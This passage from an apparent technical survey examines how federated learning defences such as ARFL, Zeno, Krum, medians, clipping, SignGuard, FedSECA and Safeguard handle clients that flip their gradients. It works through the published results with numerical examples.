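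This pattern is more persuasive than FedLAW's win. A badly tuned baseline would probably have lagged by a similar amount under every attack, but this baseline fell furthest behind where the losses should be least informative. Parsa and colleagues also helped the baseline somewhat by letting it use its newest weights immediately, as FedLAW does.

Still, the evidence is limited. They built the baseline themselves as a simplified form of their own method, and they show the comparison only as curves, without figures for the delay or the difference in accuracy. The test used one easy dataset and ten clients. With q = 0.9 and ten digits, each client probably held mostly one digit, so the attackers' data differed sharply from everyone else's. By the reasoning above, the attackers' losses should diverge from the other clients' fairly soon. Loss-only weighting might take longer when clients hold more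 similar data, although a plain flip also does less damage then.

### Published schemes that use reported losses

Several published schemes use reported losses to weight clients. Some give less weight to clients with high losses, because their data may be bad. Others give these clients more weight, because a high loss can also mean that the model hasn't learned their data yet.

Li, Ngai and colleagues (2021), in *Auto-weighted Robust Federated Learning with Corrupted Data Sources*, take the first approach. In their method, ARFL, each client returns its training loss along with its new parameters, and the server sets

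w_i = (m_i/M_p) × max(0, 1 + M_p(f̄_p − f_i)/ρ)

Here m_i is the client's number of examples. Only the p clients with the lowest losses get any weight, and M_p and f̄_p are their total number of examples and their average loss. The setting ρ controls how strongly the weights depend on the losses. A very large ρ gives the FedAvg weights, while a ρ close to zero gives all the weight to the client with the lowest loss. In their tests with corrupted data, Li and colleagues set ρ to the total number of examples across all clients. With that setting, if all clients have the same number of examples and all still get some weight, a client whose loss is 0.1 above the average loses 10% of its weight.

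ARFL works well against corrupted data, the problem it was designed for. On CIFAR-10, when half the clients had shuffled labels, ARFL reached 69.66% accuracy and FedAvg 47.00%. ARFL reached 73.42% on clean data. On FEMNIST, where clients' data differ even before any corruption, ARFL reached 81.35% and FedAvg 39.69% with half the clients shuffled. But Li and colleagues assume that corrupted clients have higher losses than honest ones under the best shared model. They tested shuffled labels, false labels and noisy inputs, all of which change the data. A client that flips its gradient can keep its data clean, so its loss under that model need not be higher than an honest client's.

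ARFL also reacts slowly when few clients take part in each round, because the server relies on the last loss it received from each client. In the FEMNIST tests, it drew 32 of 1,039 clients per round, so an average of about 32 rounds passed before it drew the same client again. An attacker whose loss had started to rise would keep submitting updates under a weight based on an outdated loss.

Other schemes favour clients with high losses. Cho and Wang (2020), in *Client Selection in Federated Learning*, found that choosing these clients makes training converge faster. Their method, Power-of-Choice, converged up to three times as fast as random selection and had 10% higher test accuracy. *Bandit-based Communication-Efficient Client Selection Strategies for Federated Learning* (2020) describes a version in which the server requests losses on the current model from a set of candidates and picks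 those with the highest. The faster convergence comes with an error floor, a remaining error that further training doesn't remove.

Fairness is another reason to favour high losses. *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning* (2019) proposes q-FFL to make accuracy more even across devices. *A Fair Federated Learning Framework for Collaborative Network Traffic Prediction* (2025) applies it to telecoms operators that train a shared traffic model. The method raises each client's loss to a power, so updates from clients with high losses count for more. That power is also called q, but it is unrelated to the q in the FedLAW experiments.

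The two-group example shows what four flipping clients out of ten would gain or lose under each scheme. The first three columns give the flipping clients' combined share of the next update for three sets of reported losses, and the last gives the model's final value if it starts at θ = 0.5. For q-FFL, the example weights each update in proportion to the client's loss. For Power-of-Choice, the server picks the four clients with the highest losses from all ten.

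| Scheme | All losses equal | Honest 0.101, attackers 0.151 | Honest 1.02, attackers 0.09 | Final θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 40% | 40% | 40% | −2 |
| Loss-only weighting | 40% on average | 0% | 67% | 0 |
| ARFL | 40% | 39% | 62% | −0.33 |
| q-FFL | 40% | 50% | 6% | −6.9 |
| Power-of-Choice | 40% on average | 100% | 0% | none |

None of the schemes reduces the attackers' expected share when all losses are equal. When losses differ, schemes that favour low losses give the attackers more influence while the model fits their data well, and schemes that favour high losses do so once it fits their data badly.

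Flipping gradients tends to worsen the model's fit to the attackers' own data over time, so schemes that favour clients with high losses can reinforce the attack. In the example, Power-of-Choice ends up selecting only the four attackers. The model's distance from the value that best fits their data, 1, then grows by 10% each round, so it doubles about every seven rounds. ARFL limits the damage but never removes the attackers. Their combined weight falls from 40% to 20% and stays there, because at that weight their flipped gradients exactly cancel the honest clients' gradients.

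*A Snapshot of the Frontiers of Client Selection in Federated Learning* (2022) warns that malicious clients may change their behaviour or data to make the server more likely to select them. If the server favours clients with high losses, a client that flips its gradient may not need to do this, because the attack can raise the loss it truthfully reports.

*Oort* (2020), a system for choosing participants, scores a client by its number of examples multiplied by the root mean square of their losses, so larger losses make a client more likely to be favored in future rounds. The losses come from local training, so they can depend on how the client trains as well as on the model it received. An attacker that trains honestly and flips the finished update would still report normal losses. If the attacker used gradient ascent instead, its loss would rise during training. In the earlier quadratic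 example, ten local steps reduce an honest client's loss to 12% of its starting value, while ten steps of gradient ascent raise the loss to 6.7 times its starting value. An attacker that truthfully reported those rising losses would score as an especially useful client. *Oort* also lets clients add noise to their losses for privacy, which would make small differences between honest and malicious clients harder to detect.

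## Loss tests that the server runs on its own data

A server that holds some data of its own can test a client's vector by applying it to a copy of the model and measuring how the loss on that data changes. Unlike loss-only weighting, this tests the submitted vector itself, so an attacker can no longer hide a harmful vector by reporting its loss honestly.

In the earlier example, ten clients have the loss ½θ² and four of them flip their gradients. Suppose the server also holds data with this loss. At θ = 1 and a step size of 0.1, an honest vector moves the copy to 0.9 and lowers the loss from 0.5 to 0.405, while a flipped vector moves it to 1.1 and raises the loss to 0.605. If the server drops the four clients whose vectors give the highest loss, it removes every attacker in the first round.

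### Zeno's score

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Zeno*, built a defence on this idea. Each round has four steps:

1. The server waits for all the vectors and then draws a few examples at random from its own data.
2. It measures f_r(θ), the loss of the current model on those examples.
3. For each client, it measures the loss again after a trial step and computes the score f_r(θ) − f_r(θ − αv_i) − ρ‖v_i‖².
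4. It drops the b clients with the lowest scores and averages the remaining vectors.

The first two terms of the score give the fall in loss. The third penalizes the vector's squared length, with a strength set by ρ. Xie and colleagues reason that a short vector does less harm even if it is malicious, and that honest vectors can cancel it more easily. With their value of 0.0005 for ρ, an honest vector in the example scores 0.0945, a plain flip scores −0.1055, and a flip with λ = 4 scores −0.488. An honest vector and its plain flip have the same length, so the penalty helps only against scaled flips.

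The server draws its examples after the vectors arrive, so attackers cannot tailor their vectors to those examples. The server needs an estimate of δ because b must be at least the number of malicious clients. Xie and colleagues require only one honest client, rather than an honest majority, because the server compares each vector with the server's own data and not with the other vectors.

### Why a flip reverses the score

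For a small trial step, the fall in loss is approximately

f_r(θ) − f_r(θ − αv) ≈ α⟨g_S, v⟩ − ½α²vᵀHv

Here g_S is the gradient of the loss on the server's examples, and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes the curvature. The first term is the step size times the vector's alignment with g_S. If a client replaces g with −λg, this term changes from α⟨g_S, g⟩ to −λα⟨g_S, g⟩. The server therefore measures alignment without computing a gradient, unlike other defences that compute a trusted reference gradient.

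The curvature term is the same for v and −v. In the example, the first term is ±0.1 and the curvature term is 0.005, so the honest vector lowers the loss by 0.095 and the flipped one raises it by 0.105. With a larger step or a longer vector, the curvature term can outweigh the first term, and then even an honest vector raises the loss. Ranking is safer than a fixed threshold of zero because curvature lowers the scores of a vector and its plain flip equally.

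### How many examples the server needs

The server has only a sample of the data, so it can get the sign of a vector's effect wrong. Suppose an honest vector lowers the loss on average, but the standard deviation of its effect across examples is five times the average effect. Over ten examples, the standard deviation of the mean is 5/√10, or about 1.6, times the average effect. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the honest vector then appears harmful about 26% of the time. With 100 examples, it appears harmful about 2% of the time.

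| Examples the server uses | Spread 2 times the mean effect | 5 times | 10 times | 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 42% | 46% | 48% |
| 4 | 16% | 34% | 42% | 46% |
| 10 | 6% | 26% | 38% | 44% |
| 100 | under 0.1% | 2% | 16% | 31% |
| 1,000 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 6% |

The ratio usually grows during training because the average gradient shrinks towards zero as the model approaches a minimum, while the gradients of individual examples still point in different directions. So a sample that is large enough in the first rounds may be too small later.

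The server tests all clients on the same examples, so these errors do not average out across clients. In the ten-client case, a misleading sample puts all four attackers at the top of the ranking, and the server keeps them along with two honest clients. With ten examples and a ratio of five, this happens in 26% of rounds. Under plain flips, the model still makes 65% of its normal progress on average, compared with 20% under FedAvg. With λ = 4, it makes only 12%. If the server used a single example, attackers with λ = 4 would move the model toward higher loss on average.

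That last result conflicts with a claim by Xie and colleagues. Their convergence bound does not depend on the noise in the server's sample, so they conclude that one example is enough in theory. But their proof averages over the possible samples as if the ranking did not depend on which one the server drew. The ranking does depend on the sample, because the server keeps the vectors that score best on it. In the ten-client example, the honest vectors contain no noise, so for a small step size the bound implies at least half the normal progress. With one example and λ = 4, the loss rises instead. One example did work in their experiments, but against flipped labels, a weaker attack.

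### Conflicting results for Zeno

Published tests of Zeno under sign flipping gave very different results. Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent*, report that it "completely fails". With four attackers among ten clients, Zeno reached 22.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 81.4% for a plain average and 91.7% for training on the honest clients alone. They attribute the failure to the server's ten examples, which they consider too few to show whether a gradient has the wrong sign. By contrast, Li, Wan and colleagues (2022), in *Shielding Federated Learning*, found that Zeno came close to an unattacked baseline on MNIST, even when half the clients or more were malicious.

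| | Xie and colleagues | Allen-Zhu and colleagues | Li, Wan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | CIFAR-10, five-layer network | CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | MNIST, small convolutional network |
| What attackers send | Negative gradient, the same one from all attackers | Each attacker's own negative gradient | Whole model multiplied by −0.8 |
| Malicious clients | 8 or 12 of 20 | 4 of 10 | 40%, 50% or 60% of 30 |
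| Server's examples | 4 | 10 | Not stated for Zeno |
| Client's batch | 100 | 10 | Not stated |
| Step size | 0.1 | Best of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 | Not stated |
| Result for Zeno | Converges in both cases | 22.4% accuracy | Close to the baseline |

The MNIST result is weak evidence about flipped gradients, because the attackers in that experiment reversed the whole model instead of the update. If honest training moves a parameter from 0.50 to 0.47, a flipped update gives 0.53, but multiplying the whole model by −0.8 gives about −0.38. The second change probably ruins the network's predictions on almost any image, so a handful of examples is enough to expose it.

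The two CIFAR-10 results are harder to reconcile, since Zeno succeeded with four server examples and failed with ten. One difference is the size of the clients' batches, which matters because the alignment ⟨g_S, v⟩ contains noise from the client's examples as well as the server's. When most of both gradients is noise, the error in their inner product is inversely proportional to the square root of the product of the two sample sizes. That product was 400 (4 × 100) for Xie and colleagues and 100 (10 × 10) for Allen-Zhu and colleagues. If single examples were equally noisy in both experiments, Xie and colleagues' test had half the error despite using fewer server examples.

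Noise alone still doesn't explain an accuracy of 22.4%. At worst, it should make the ranking random, and six clients drawn at random have the same expected gradient as the plain average, which reached 81.4%. Random selection adds variance, but probably not enough to lower accuracy by 59 percentage points. Zeno's accuracy also fell from 74.5% when attackers used λ = 0.6 to 33.4% at λ = 0.7. Under random selection, that change would reduce the expected step only from 36% to 32% of its normal length. A drop this steep looks more like training becoming unstable than gradually slowing down.

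Allen-Zhu and colleagues also found that Zeno can keep bad gradients more often than honest ones. When attackers sent gradients that were 1,000 iterations old, the server kept each stale gradient 63% of the time and each honest one 58% of the time. Against flipped labels, Zeno reached 91.7% accuracy even though it could not identify the attackers, because that attack did little harm. High final accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a loss test has identified the attackers.

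### Leaving one client out

A server can also measure how much worse the combined model becomes when it includes a given client's submission. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019) proposes two rules that do this. For each client, the server builds one combined model with the client's submission and one without it, then compares them on a small validation set. Loss-function-based rejection (LFR) drops the clients that raise the loss most, and error-rate-based rejection (ERR) drops those that raise the error rate most. As with Zeno, the server must choose in advance how many clients to drop.

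In the ten-client example, averaging all ten vectors takes the model from 1 to 0.98. If one attacker were left out, the model would reach 0.967, so including that attacker raises the loss by 0.013. Including an honest client lowers the loss by 0.009. LFR would therefore remove the four attackers, as Zeno does.

The published experiments trained a simple linear classifier on MNIST, with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and 100 validation examples. The attackers optimised their submissions to push the combined model against its normal direction while getting past a particular aggregation rule. The experiments did not include plain sign flipping. The table gives test error rates, and each attack targets the rule in its row. The trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values for each parameter before averaging, and Krum selects the one submission closest to its neighbours.

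| Aggregation rule | No attack or rejection | Attack, no rejection | Attack with ERR | Attack with LFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 12% | 23% | 21% | 12% |
| Krum | 14% | 72% | 62% | 58% |

LFR undid the attack on the trimmed mean, but ERR barely helped, probably because one client in 100 hardly changes the combined model. With 100 validation examples, the error rate can only move in steps of one percentage point, which makes many clients appear to have no effect. The loss, however, changes even when no prediction does.

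Neither rule protected Krum. The attackers submit similar models so that Krum will choose one of them. If the server leaves that one out, Krum may choose another of them, and the loss barely changes. Rejection can also do harm by removing honest clients. When attackers used submissions designed for Krum to attack the trimmed mean, the error rate was 15% without rejection and 18% with LFR.

### Scoring clients in groups

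Shapley values avoid the problem of testing a client against only one group. They come from cooperative game theory, where they are used to divide a group's earnings among its members. If clients join the group one at a time, each one changes the combined model's accuracy by some amount when it joins. A client's Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible joining orders.

Suppose client A holds the digits 0 to 4, client B holds 5 to 9, and client M is malicious. The starting model is 10% accurate, A or B alone raises it to 50%, and together they raise it to 90%. Adding M to A or B alone lowers accuracy from 50% to 30%, adding it to both lowers it from 90% to 60%, and M by itself leaves it at 10%. Averaged over the six orders in which the clients can be added, A and B each contribute 33 percentage points and M contributes −17. A client with unusual data can have a high average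 contribution if it supplies what a group of other clients lacks, even when its own model is poor.

*FedSV* (Otmani, El-Azouzi and Labatut, 2025) uses these values to find malicious clients. Twenty clients can join in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, so the server samples a few and pairs each with its reverse to reduce the error. It measures accuracy on test data, averages each client's value over successive rounds and checks whether the averages form two clusters. If they do, it drops the clients in the lower cluster; otherwise it keeps everyone. The server therefore doesn't need to know how many clients are malicious.

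The FedSV experiments used MNIST with 20 clients, each holding only three of the ten digits. Under sign flipping, FedSV's accuracy stayed close to that of FedAvg without attackers, even when about half the clients were malicious. Multi-Krum, which averages several mutually close submissions, broke down when around half the clients were malicious, even when it was given the number of attackers. When it was instead set to assume that half were malicious, it did worse with 20% attackers than with 40%. At 20%, the attackers held half the examples of 0, 1 and 2, and Multi-Krum excluded the honest clients who held the rest because their models looked unusual.

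This is encouraging for heterogeneous data, but Otmani and colleagues flipped the signs of the model's weights, not those of the update. That makes a malicious submission much easier to recognise, as in the MNIST test of Zeno. A flipped update changes accuracy far less in a single round, so the server might have to sample many more groups to detect it.

### Clean and representative data

Loss tests work best when clients' data resemble the server's. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* assumes both come from the same distribution. The server measures the loss of every submitted model, groups the models into a low-loss and a high-loss cluster, and averages those in the low-loss cluster. In tests with ten clients on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, this method outperformed the plain mean, trimmed mean, median, Krum and Multi-Krum under attacks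 that included flipped updates.

Suppose the server keeps only the model with the lowest loss on its own data, and that this loss is always within ε of the true loss. The chosen model's true loss is then at most 2ε above that of the best honest model, however many clients are malicious. *FedGreed* (2025) uses a similar trusted loss and requires one trusted client per round. The server can act as that client by training on its own data.

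The guarantee weakens when the server's data leave out some of the kinds of data that clients hold, because ε then stays large however many examples the server collects. If the server's X-rays all come from adults, an honest update from a children's hospital may raise the server's loss and be mistaken for an attack. In the earlier two-group example, suppose the server's data match the majority, whose loss is ½θ². At θ = 0.5, an honest minority client submits −0.5 and fails the test, while one that flips its gradient submits 0.5 and passes. The test keeps the model near the majority's best value, but only by rejecting updates that would help it fit the minority's data.

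Small samples cause the same problem even when the full dataset is representative. A random sample of ten images from ten equally common digit classes contains no sevens 35% of the time. If the attackers hold most of the sevens, the server may then measure little harm from a gradient that makes the model worse at recognising sevens. With 100 images from 100 equally common classes, any given class is missing 37% of the time.

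Zeno's theory for heterogeneous clients assumes that the server knows the entire training dataset. This assumption suits volunteer computing, the setting Xie and colleagues have in mind, where a coordinator hands out pieces of its own data, but it doesn't suit hospitals that keep their data private. Even with this assumption, their bound includes an error that further training does not remove and that grows with the share of clients the server drops. Li, Wan and colleagues tested Zeno on strongly heterogeneous MNIST data with half the clients malicious, and its accuracy was 15% to 30% below that of their own defence.

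One response is to use several trusted datasets, as *FoggyTrust* (Rassou and Gonzalez, 2026) does for a defence based on reference gradients. It groups clients with similar data under intermediate servers, each of which evaluates only its own group. In a hospital federation, the server for the children's hospitals could then use a trusted children's dataset, though someone would still have to collect and check it.

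Testing every client also takes time. With 20 clients and four examples, Zeno runs 84 single-example loss evaluations per round, four for the current model and 80 for the trial steps. With 5,000 phones and 100 examples, it would run about 500,000. Li, Wan and colleagues timed 1,000 rounds and measured 20.5 hours for Zeno and 16 to 18 hours for the other methods.

### Training language models with anonymous contributors

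The data requirement is easier to meet when the training data are public. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes Gauntlet, a system on the Bittensor blockchain network that lets anyone help train a language model and pays contributors according to how useful their updates are. A validator, acting as the server, draws text from the public dataset that contributors train on and scores each update by how much it lowers the loss, as Zeno does but without the length penalty.

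Gauntlet takes a smaller trial step than the training step, because larger trial steps gave more negative scores and less consistent rankings. This may be because halving the step halves the alignment term in the expansion above but quarters the curvature term. The trial step also uses only the sign of each entry in the update, so an attacker gains nothing by scaling a flipped update. The system rescales all updates to the same length before averaging them.

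Lidin and colleagues found that a contributor's score could change greatly between rounds, even if its strategy stayed the same. Rankings within a round were more reliable, so the validator feeds them into OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games. The validator also assigns each contributor its own text and checks whether the contributor's update improves the model more on that text than on other text. This check is meant to catch contributors who copy someone else's work, but a flipped gradient should fail it too, since it usually does the most harm on the text that produced it.

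The team used Gauntlet to train a model with 1.2 billion parameters over 20,000 rounds, averaging updates from the 15 highest-rated contributors in each round. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes using it to train a model with 72 billion parameters. These runs show that loss tests can work at a scale far beyond MNIST, but we can't tell from them how many flipped gradients the system can withstand, because in an open network nobody knows what fraction of the contributors is malicious.

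In the smaller run, the validator could test only five contributors per round. If it chose them at random from 100, each would wait an average of 20 rounds between tests. A contributor with a good rating could start flipping its gradients and remain among the top 15 until its next test, or longer if one bad result did not lower its rating enough. Gauntlet more often runs checks that need less computation, which cover timing, file format and whether a contributor's model is up to date, but a flipped gradient can pass all of them.

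## Defences that compare the submitted gradients

A server with no data of its own can still compare the vectors it receives with one another, or with vectors from earlier rounds. Most published defences against malicious clients do this. They work without reported losses but need most clients to be honest.

Whether comparing the submitted gradients exposes a flipped one depends largely on noise. If every honest client sent the same gradient g, a client that sent −g would stand out. But when clients use small batches, the random part of a gradient can be several times longer than the part that all clients share. A flip reverses both parts, but reversed noise looks like any other noise, so only the shared part can reveal the flip.

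### Distances between submissions

Blanchard and colleagues proposed Krum in 2017. For each of the K submitted gradients, the server adds up the squared distances to the K − M − 2 other gradients nearest to it, where M is the assumed number of malicious clients. The server updates the model with the gradient that has the lowest total and discards the rest.

Suppose the true gradient has length 1 and each client's vector also contains independent noise of length 5. Random vectors with millions of entries are nearly at right angles to each other, so their squared lengths add. Two honest vectors differ only in their noise and are √(25 + 25) ≈ 7.07 apart. An honest and a flipped vector also differ by twice the true gradient, so they are √(4 + 25 + 25) ≈ 7.35 apart, only 4% farther than two honest vectors.

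With four attackers among ten clients, Krum adds up each client's squared distances to its four nearest neighbours. An honest client's total is 4 × 50 = 200. An attacker has only three fellow attackers, so its fourth neighbour is an honest client and its total is 3 × 50 + 54 = 204. If an attacker's noise is by chance a little over 2% shorter than everyone else's, its total drops below 200 and Krum selects it. Attackers can also shrink their vectors on purpose. A flip with λ = 0.6 lies 6.05 from an honest vector and 4.24 from another such flip, so in this example Krum would always select an attacker.

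In the CIFAR-10 test in which Allen-Zhu and colleagues saw Zeno fail, Krum reached 57.0% accuracy under plain flips, compared with 81.4% for the plain average. At λ = 0.6, Krum reached 12.5%. The test had four attackers among ten clients, which is more than Krum's theory allows, but with three attackers Krum still reached only 70.9%. Part of the problem is that Krum uses a single client's vector, so it doesn't average out any noise. If it chose clients at random, its expected step would match FedAvg's, but the noise vector would be about 3.2 times as long.

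Multi-Krum avoids this problem by averaging several of the vectors with the lowest totals. *Byzantine-robust Federated Learning through Collaborative Malicious Gradient Filtering* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) tested it on CIFAR-10 with 50 clients that held similar data. Ten of the clients sent plain flips. Multi-Krum reached 92.4% accuracy, while the plain average reached 79.6% under attack and 93.2% without one. The paper suggests that Multi-Krum did well because it was given the exact number of attackers. The smaller malicious fraction probably helped too. In the distance example, an attacker's total would be 6% above an honest client's with ten attackers among 50 clients, compared with 2% with four among ten.

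Bulyan, which combines Krum's selection with a trimmed mean, reached 90.1% in the same test.

### Medians and trimmed means

For each parameter, the coordinate-wise median takes the middle of the clients' values. A trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. Suppose the honest value is 1 and there is no noise. If four of ten clients flip its sign, the server receives four values of −1 and six of 1. The median is still 1, and so is the trimmed mean if the server drops four values at each end.

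Noise makes the honest and flipped values overlap. The table shows how much of the honest value remains on average when many clients take part, 40% of them send plain flips, and the noise follows a normal distribution.

| Honest value divided by the standard deviation of the noise | Share left by the average | Share left by the median |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 20% | 27% |
| 3 | 20% | 68% |
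| 10 | 20% | 90% |

In the distance example, the noise is five times as long as the gradient. If both are spread evenly over the parameters, the ratio of gradient to noise in each parameter is 0.2, and the median is no better than the plain average.

The geometric median treats each client's vector as a single point and finds the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. RFA is a federated defence that uses it. The median is also a weighted average of the vectors, in which each vector's weight is inversely proportional to its distance from the median. With noise of length 5 and 40% plain flips, honest vectors lie about 5.06 from the median and flipped ones about 5.14, so the attackers' share of the weight falls only from 40% to 39.6%.

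Medians can also slow or spoil training without an attack. In attack-free tests on CIFAR-10 by Xu and colleagues, the coordinate-wise median reached 74.2% accuracy and the geometric median 65.6%, compared with 93.2% for the average. When 20% of clients used plain flips, the medians reached 70.8% and 67.8%, so most of the drop in accuracy came from the defence. The trimmed mean did better, at 85.5% under attack. A median can be misleading when a few clients supply most of the gradient for a parameter, because the middle client's value may be near zero even though the average is not.

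This also helps to explain why the coordinate-wise median reached only 22% under plain flips in the tests by Allen-Zhu and colleagues. But it also reached only 32% under flipped labels, an attack that did almost no harm to training. Their geometric median reached 59.7%. They restricted it to the vectors that clients submitted, so, like Krum, it used one noisy vector per round.

### Limits on length

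Norm clipping shortens any vector that is longer than a limit τ:

v × min(1, τ/‖v‖)

A plain flip has the same length as the honest gradient, so a length check passes both or shortens both. Benjamin, Asokan and colleagues (2024) point out in *FedSECA* that clipping by length ignores direction. Clipping does limit the flip scale, λ. In the earlier case where 20% of clients bring training to a halt with λ = 4, clipping every vector to the honest length restores the step to 60% of normal.

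Karimireddy, He and Jaggi proposed centred clipping, which limits each vector's distance from a central point c instead of its length. The server usually starts with the previous round's result as c and then updates it:

c ← c + (1/K) Σ (v_i − c) × min(1, τ/‖v_i − c‖)

Direction matters in centred clipping because a flipped vector lies on the opposite side of c from an honest one. If there is no noise, 40% of clients send plain flips, and τ is half the length of g, repeated updates settle at 0.67g, whereas the plain average is 0.2g. If g has length 1 and the noise has length 5, however, honest vectors lie about 5 from g and flipped ones about 5.39, so clipping shortens both by nearly the same amount. Centred clipping therefore works best when clients reduce the noise before they submit, for example by averaging their gradients over several rounds.

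### Signs and angles

SignGuard, Xu and colleagues' defence, compares clients by the signs of the entries in their gradient vectors. The server picks 10% of the parameters at random and computes each client's shares of positive, negative and zero entries among them. A clustering algorithm groups clients with similar shares, and the server keeps the largest group. The server also rejects vectors shorter than a tenth of the median length or longer than three times the median. It then clips the remaining vectors to the median length and averages them.

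Flipping a gradient swaps its shares of positive and negative entries. If 55% of an honest gradient's entries are positive, only 45% of the flipped gradient's are, and the clustering can separate the two. If the shares are equal, a flip doesn't change them, and the server cannot detect it by counting signs. Xu and colleagues found nearly equal shares in ResNet-18, the network they trained on CIFAR-10.

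They therefore tested two extended versions. One adds each vector's distance from a reference gradient, and the other adds its cosine similarity to that reference. Cosine similarity is the inner product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, so it is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. SignGuard has no trusted gradient to use as a reference, so it can use the previous round's result, or compare a client with every other client and take the median similarity.

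The table shows how often each version accepted honest and malicious vectors under plain flips when 10 of the 50 clients were malicious. The attackers' share can be calculated from the two acceptance rates.

| SignGuard version | Honest vectors accepted | Malicious vectors accepted | Attackers' share of accepted vectors | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs only | 68.7% | 39.1% | 12% | 88.6% |
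| Signs and distance | 75.7% | 24.4% | 7% | 91.7% |
| Signs and cosine similarity | 76.4% | 9.8% | 3% | 92.5% |

Against four more elaborate attacks in the same experiment, the version that uses only signs accepted no malicious vectors and at least 95% of the honest ones. The plain flip, though much simpler, got past this version far more often. The accuracies are the best each version reached during training, so they would not show a later decline.

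The distance example suggests why cosine similarity works better than distance. Two honest vectors have a cosine similarity of 1/26 (about 0.04), while an honest and a flipped one have −0.04. Both values are small, but they have opposite signs, and the sign doesn't depend on either vector's length. An attacker whose noise is short by chance can therefore get past Krum, but the short noise doesn't help against cosine similarity.

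A server with some trusted data can compute its own reference gradient. FLTrust, as Xu and colleagues describe it, sets each client's weight to the cosine similarity between the client's gradient and the reference, or to zero if the similarity is negative. An exact flip of the reference gets no weight, however much the attacker scales it. Like the loss tests, FLTrust can wrongly reject honest clients when the server's data are unrepresentative.

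FedSECA holds a weighted vote on the sign of each parameter's gradient. The server first finds which pairs of clients have the same sign on more than half of their entries. A client's voting weight is the number of clients it mostly agrees with, including itself, minus the number it mostly disagrees with, divided by the total number of clients. Negative weights are set to zero. The server then averages only the entries that match the winning sign. Before averaging, it limits the length of each vector and the size of each entry, and it discards the smallest 90% of each client's entries.

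Suppose two of five clients send plain flips and there is no noise. Counting itself, each honest client agrees with three clients and disagrees with two, so its voting weight is 0.2. Each attacker agrees with two and disagrees with three, so it has no vote. The server therefore adopts the honest sign for every parameter and discards all the flipped entries.

Benjamin and colleagues tested inner product manipulation, in which two attackers each sent the average honest update, reversed and multiplied by about 1.3. They did not test a plain flip of each client's own gradient. They split CIFAR-10 among five clients and EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, among seven. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1.

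| Rule | CIFAR-10, trained from scratch | EuroSAT, pre-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| Krum | 0.02 | 0.41 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.02 | 0.58 |
| Geometric median (RFA) | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Centred clipping | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| FedSECA | 0.82 | 0.95 |

The voting weights were essential. When Benjamin and colleagues gave all five clients equal votes on CIFAR-10, FedSECA's score fell from 0.82 to 0.02, even though three of the five were honest. The two attackers sent nearly the same vector, so they always voted together. Whenever the three honest clients disagree about a sign, at least one has the attackers' sign, which gives that sign a majority. If the honest signs were random, all three honest clients would agree on only a quarter of the parameters.

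FedSECA slows down as the number of clients grows, because the server compares every pair of clients. In a test on a CPU alone, combining updates from 256 clients took more than two hours, compared with about 12 seconds for FedAvg. Benjamin and colleagues recommend FedSECA for federations of organisations, where they expect fewer than 100 clients.

### Records kept over many rounds

Flipped gradients are much easier to detect if the server averages each client's vectors over many rounds, because averaging partly cancels the noise but preserves the reversed gradient. In the distance example, averaging over 100 rounds reduces each client's noise from length 5 to 0.5. Two honest averages then lie about 0.71 apart, while an honest and a flipped one lie about 2.12 apart. The flip triples the distance, compared with a 4% increase in a single round. This assumes that the true gradient stays roughly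 the same over those rounds.

Allen-Zhu and colleagues' Safeguard defence uses this idea. The server keeps a running sum of each client's vectors and looks for a client whose sum is close to those of more than half of all clients. It uses that client as the reference and removes any client whose sum is too far from the reference client's. One version keeps two sums per client, one that restarts after each pass through the data and one that restarts after every six passes. The longer sum can reveal weaker attacks.

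When Allen-Zhu and colleagues tested Safeguard against plain flips on CIFAR-10, it caught all four attackers within 150 iterations, less than a third of the way through the first of 140 passes over the data. At iteration 150, honest clients' summed gradients were at most 6.9 from the reference, while an attacker's could be more than 11 away. Safeguard reached about 92% accuracy, as high as training on the honest clients alone. On CIFAR-100 it reached 68%, compared with 38% for the plain average and 11% for Krum. The evidence that Safeguard works against plain flips is stronger than the evidence for the other rules tested, because Allen-Zhu and colleagues checked which clients it removed as well as the final accuracy.

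Momentum is a simpler way to use past gradients. Each client submits a running average, for example 90% of its previous average plus 10% of its new gradient. In the distance example, this reduces the noise from 5 to about 1.15. Two honest vectors are then 1.62 apart, while an honest vector and a flipped one are 2.57 apart. If clients keep 99% of the previous average instead, these distances fall to 0.50 and 2.06, but the average contains older gradients, computed on models the server has since changed. The server can apply centred clipping or another one-round rule to these averages without storing a history for every client.

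Safeguard requires the server to recognise each client from round to round. SignGuard doesn't, and Xu and colleagues assume that submissions are anonymous. Allen-Zhu and colleagues partly address changing identities by readmitting every client at regular intervals and restarting detection. Phones pose a more basic problem because they take part so rarely. If a server selects 5,000 of a million phones per round, a given phone takes part about once in 200 rounds, so collecting 100 vectors from it would take about 20,000 rounds.

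### When honest clients hold different data

Averaging over time doesn't remove lasting differences between honest clients. Suppose two hospitals' true gradients have length 1 and are at right angles. After 100 rounds, their averages lie about 1.58 apart, more than twice the distance between hospitals with the same data. If their gradients point in opposite directions, the distance is 2.12, the same distance that a flipped gradient produces. Allen-Zhu and colleagues avoid this problem in their theory by assuming that all honest gradients have the same expected value.

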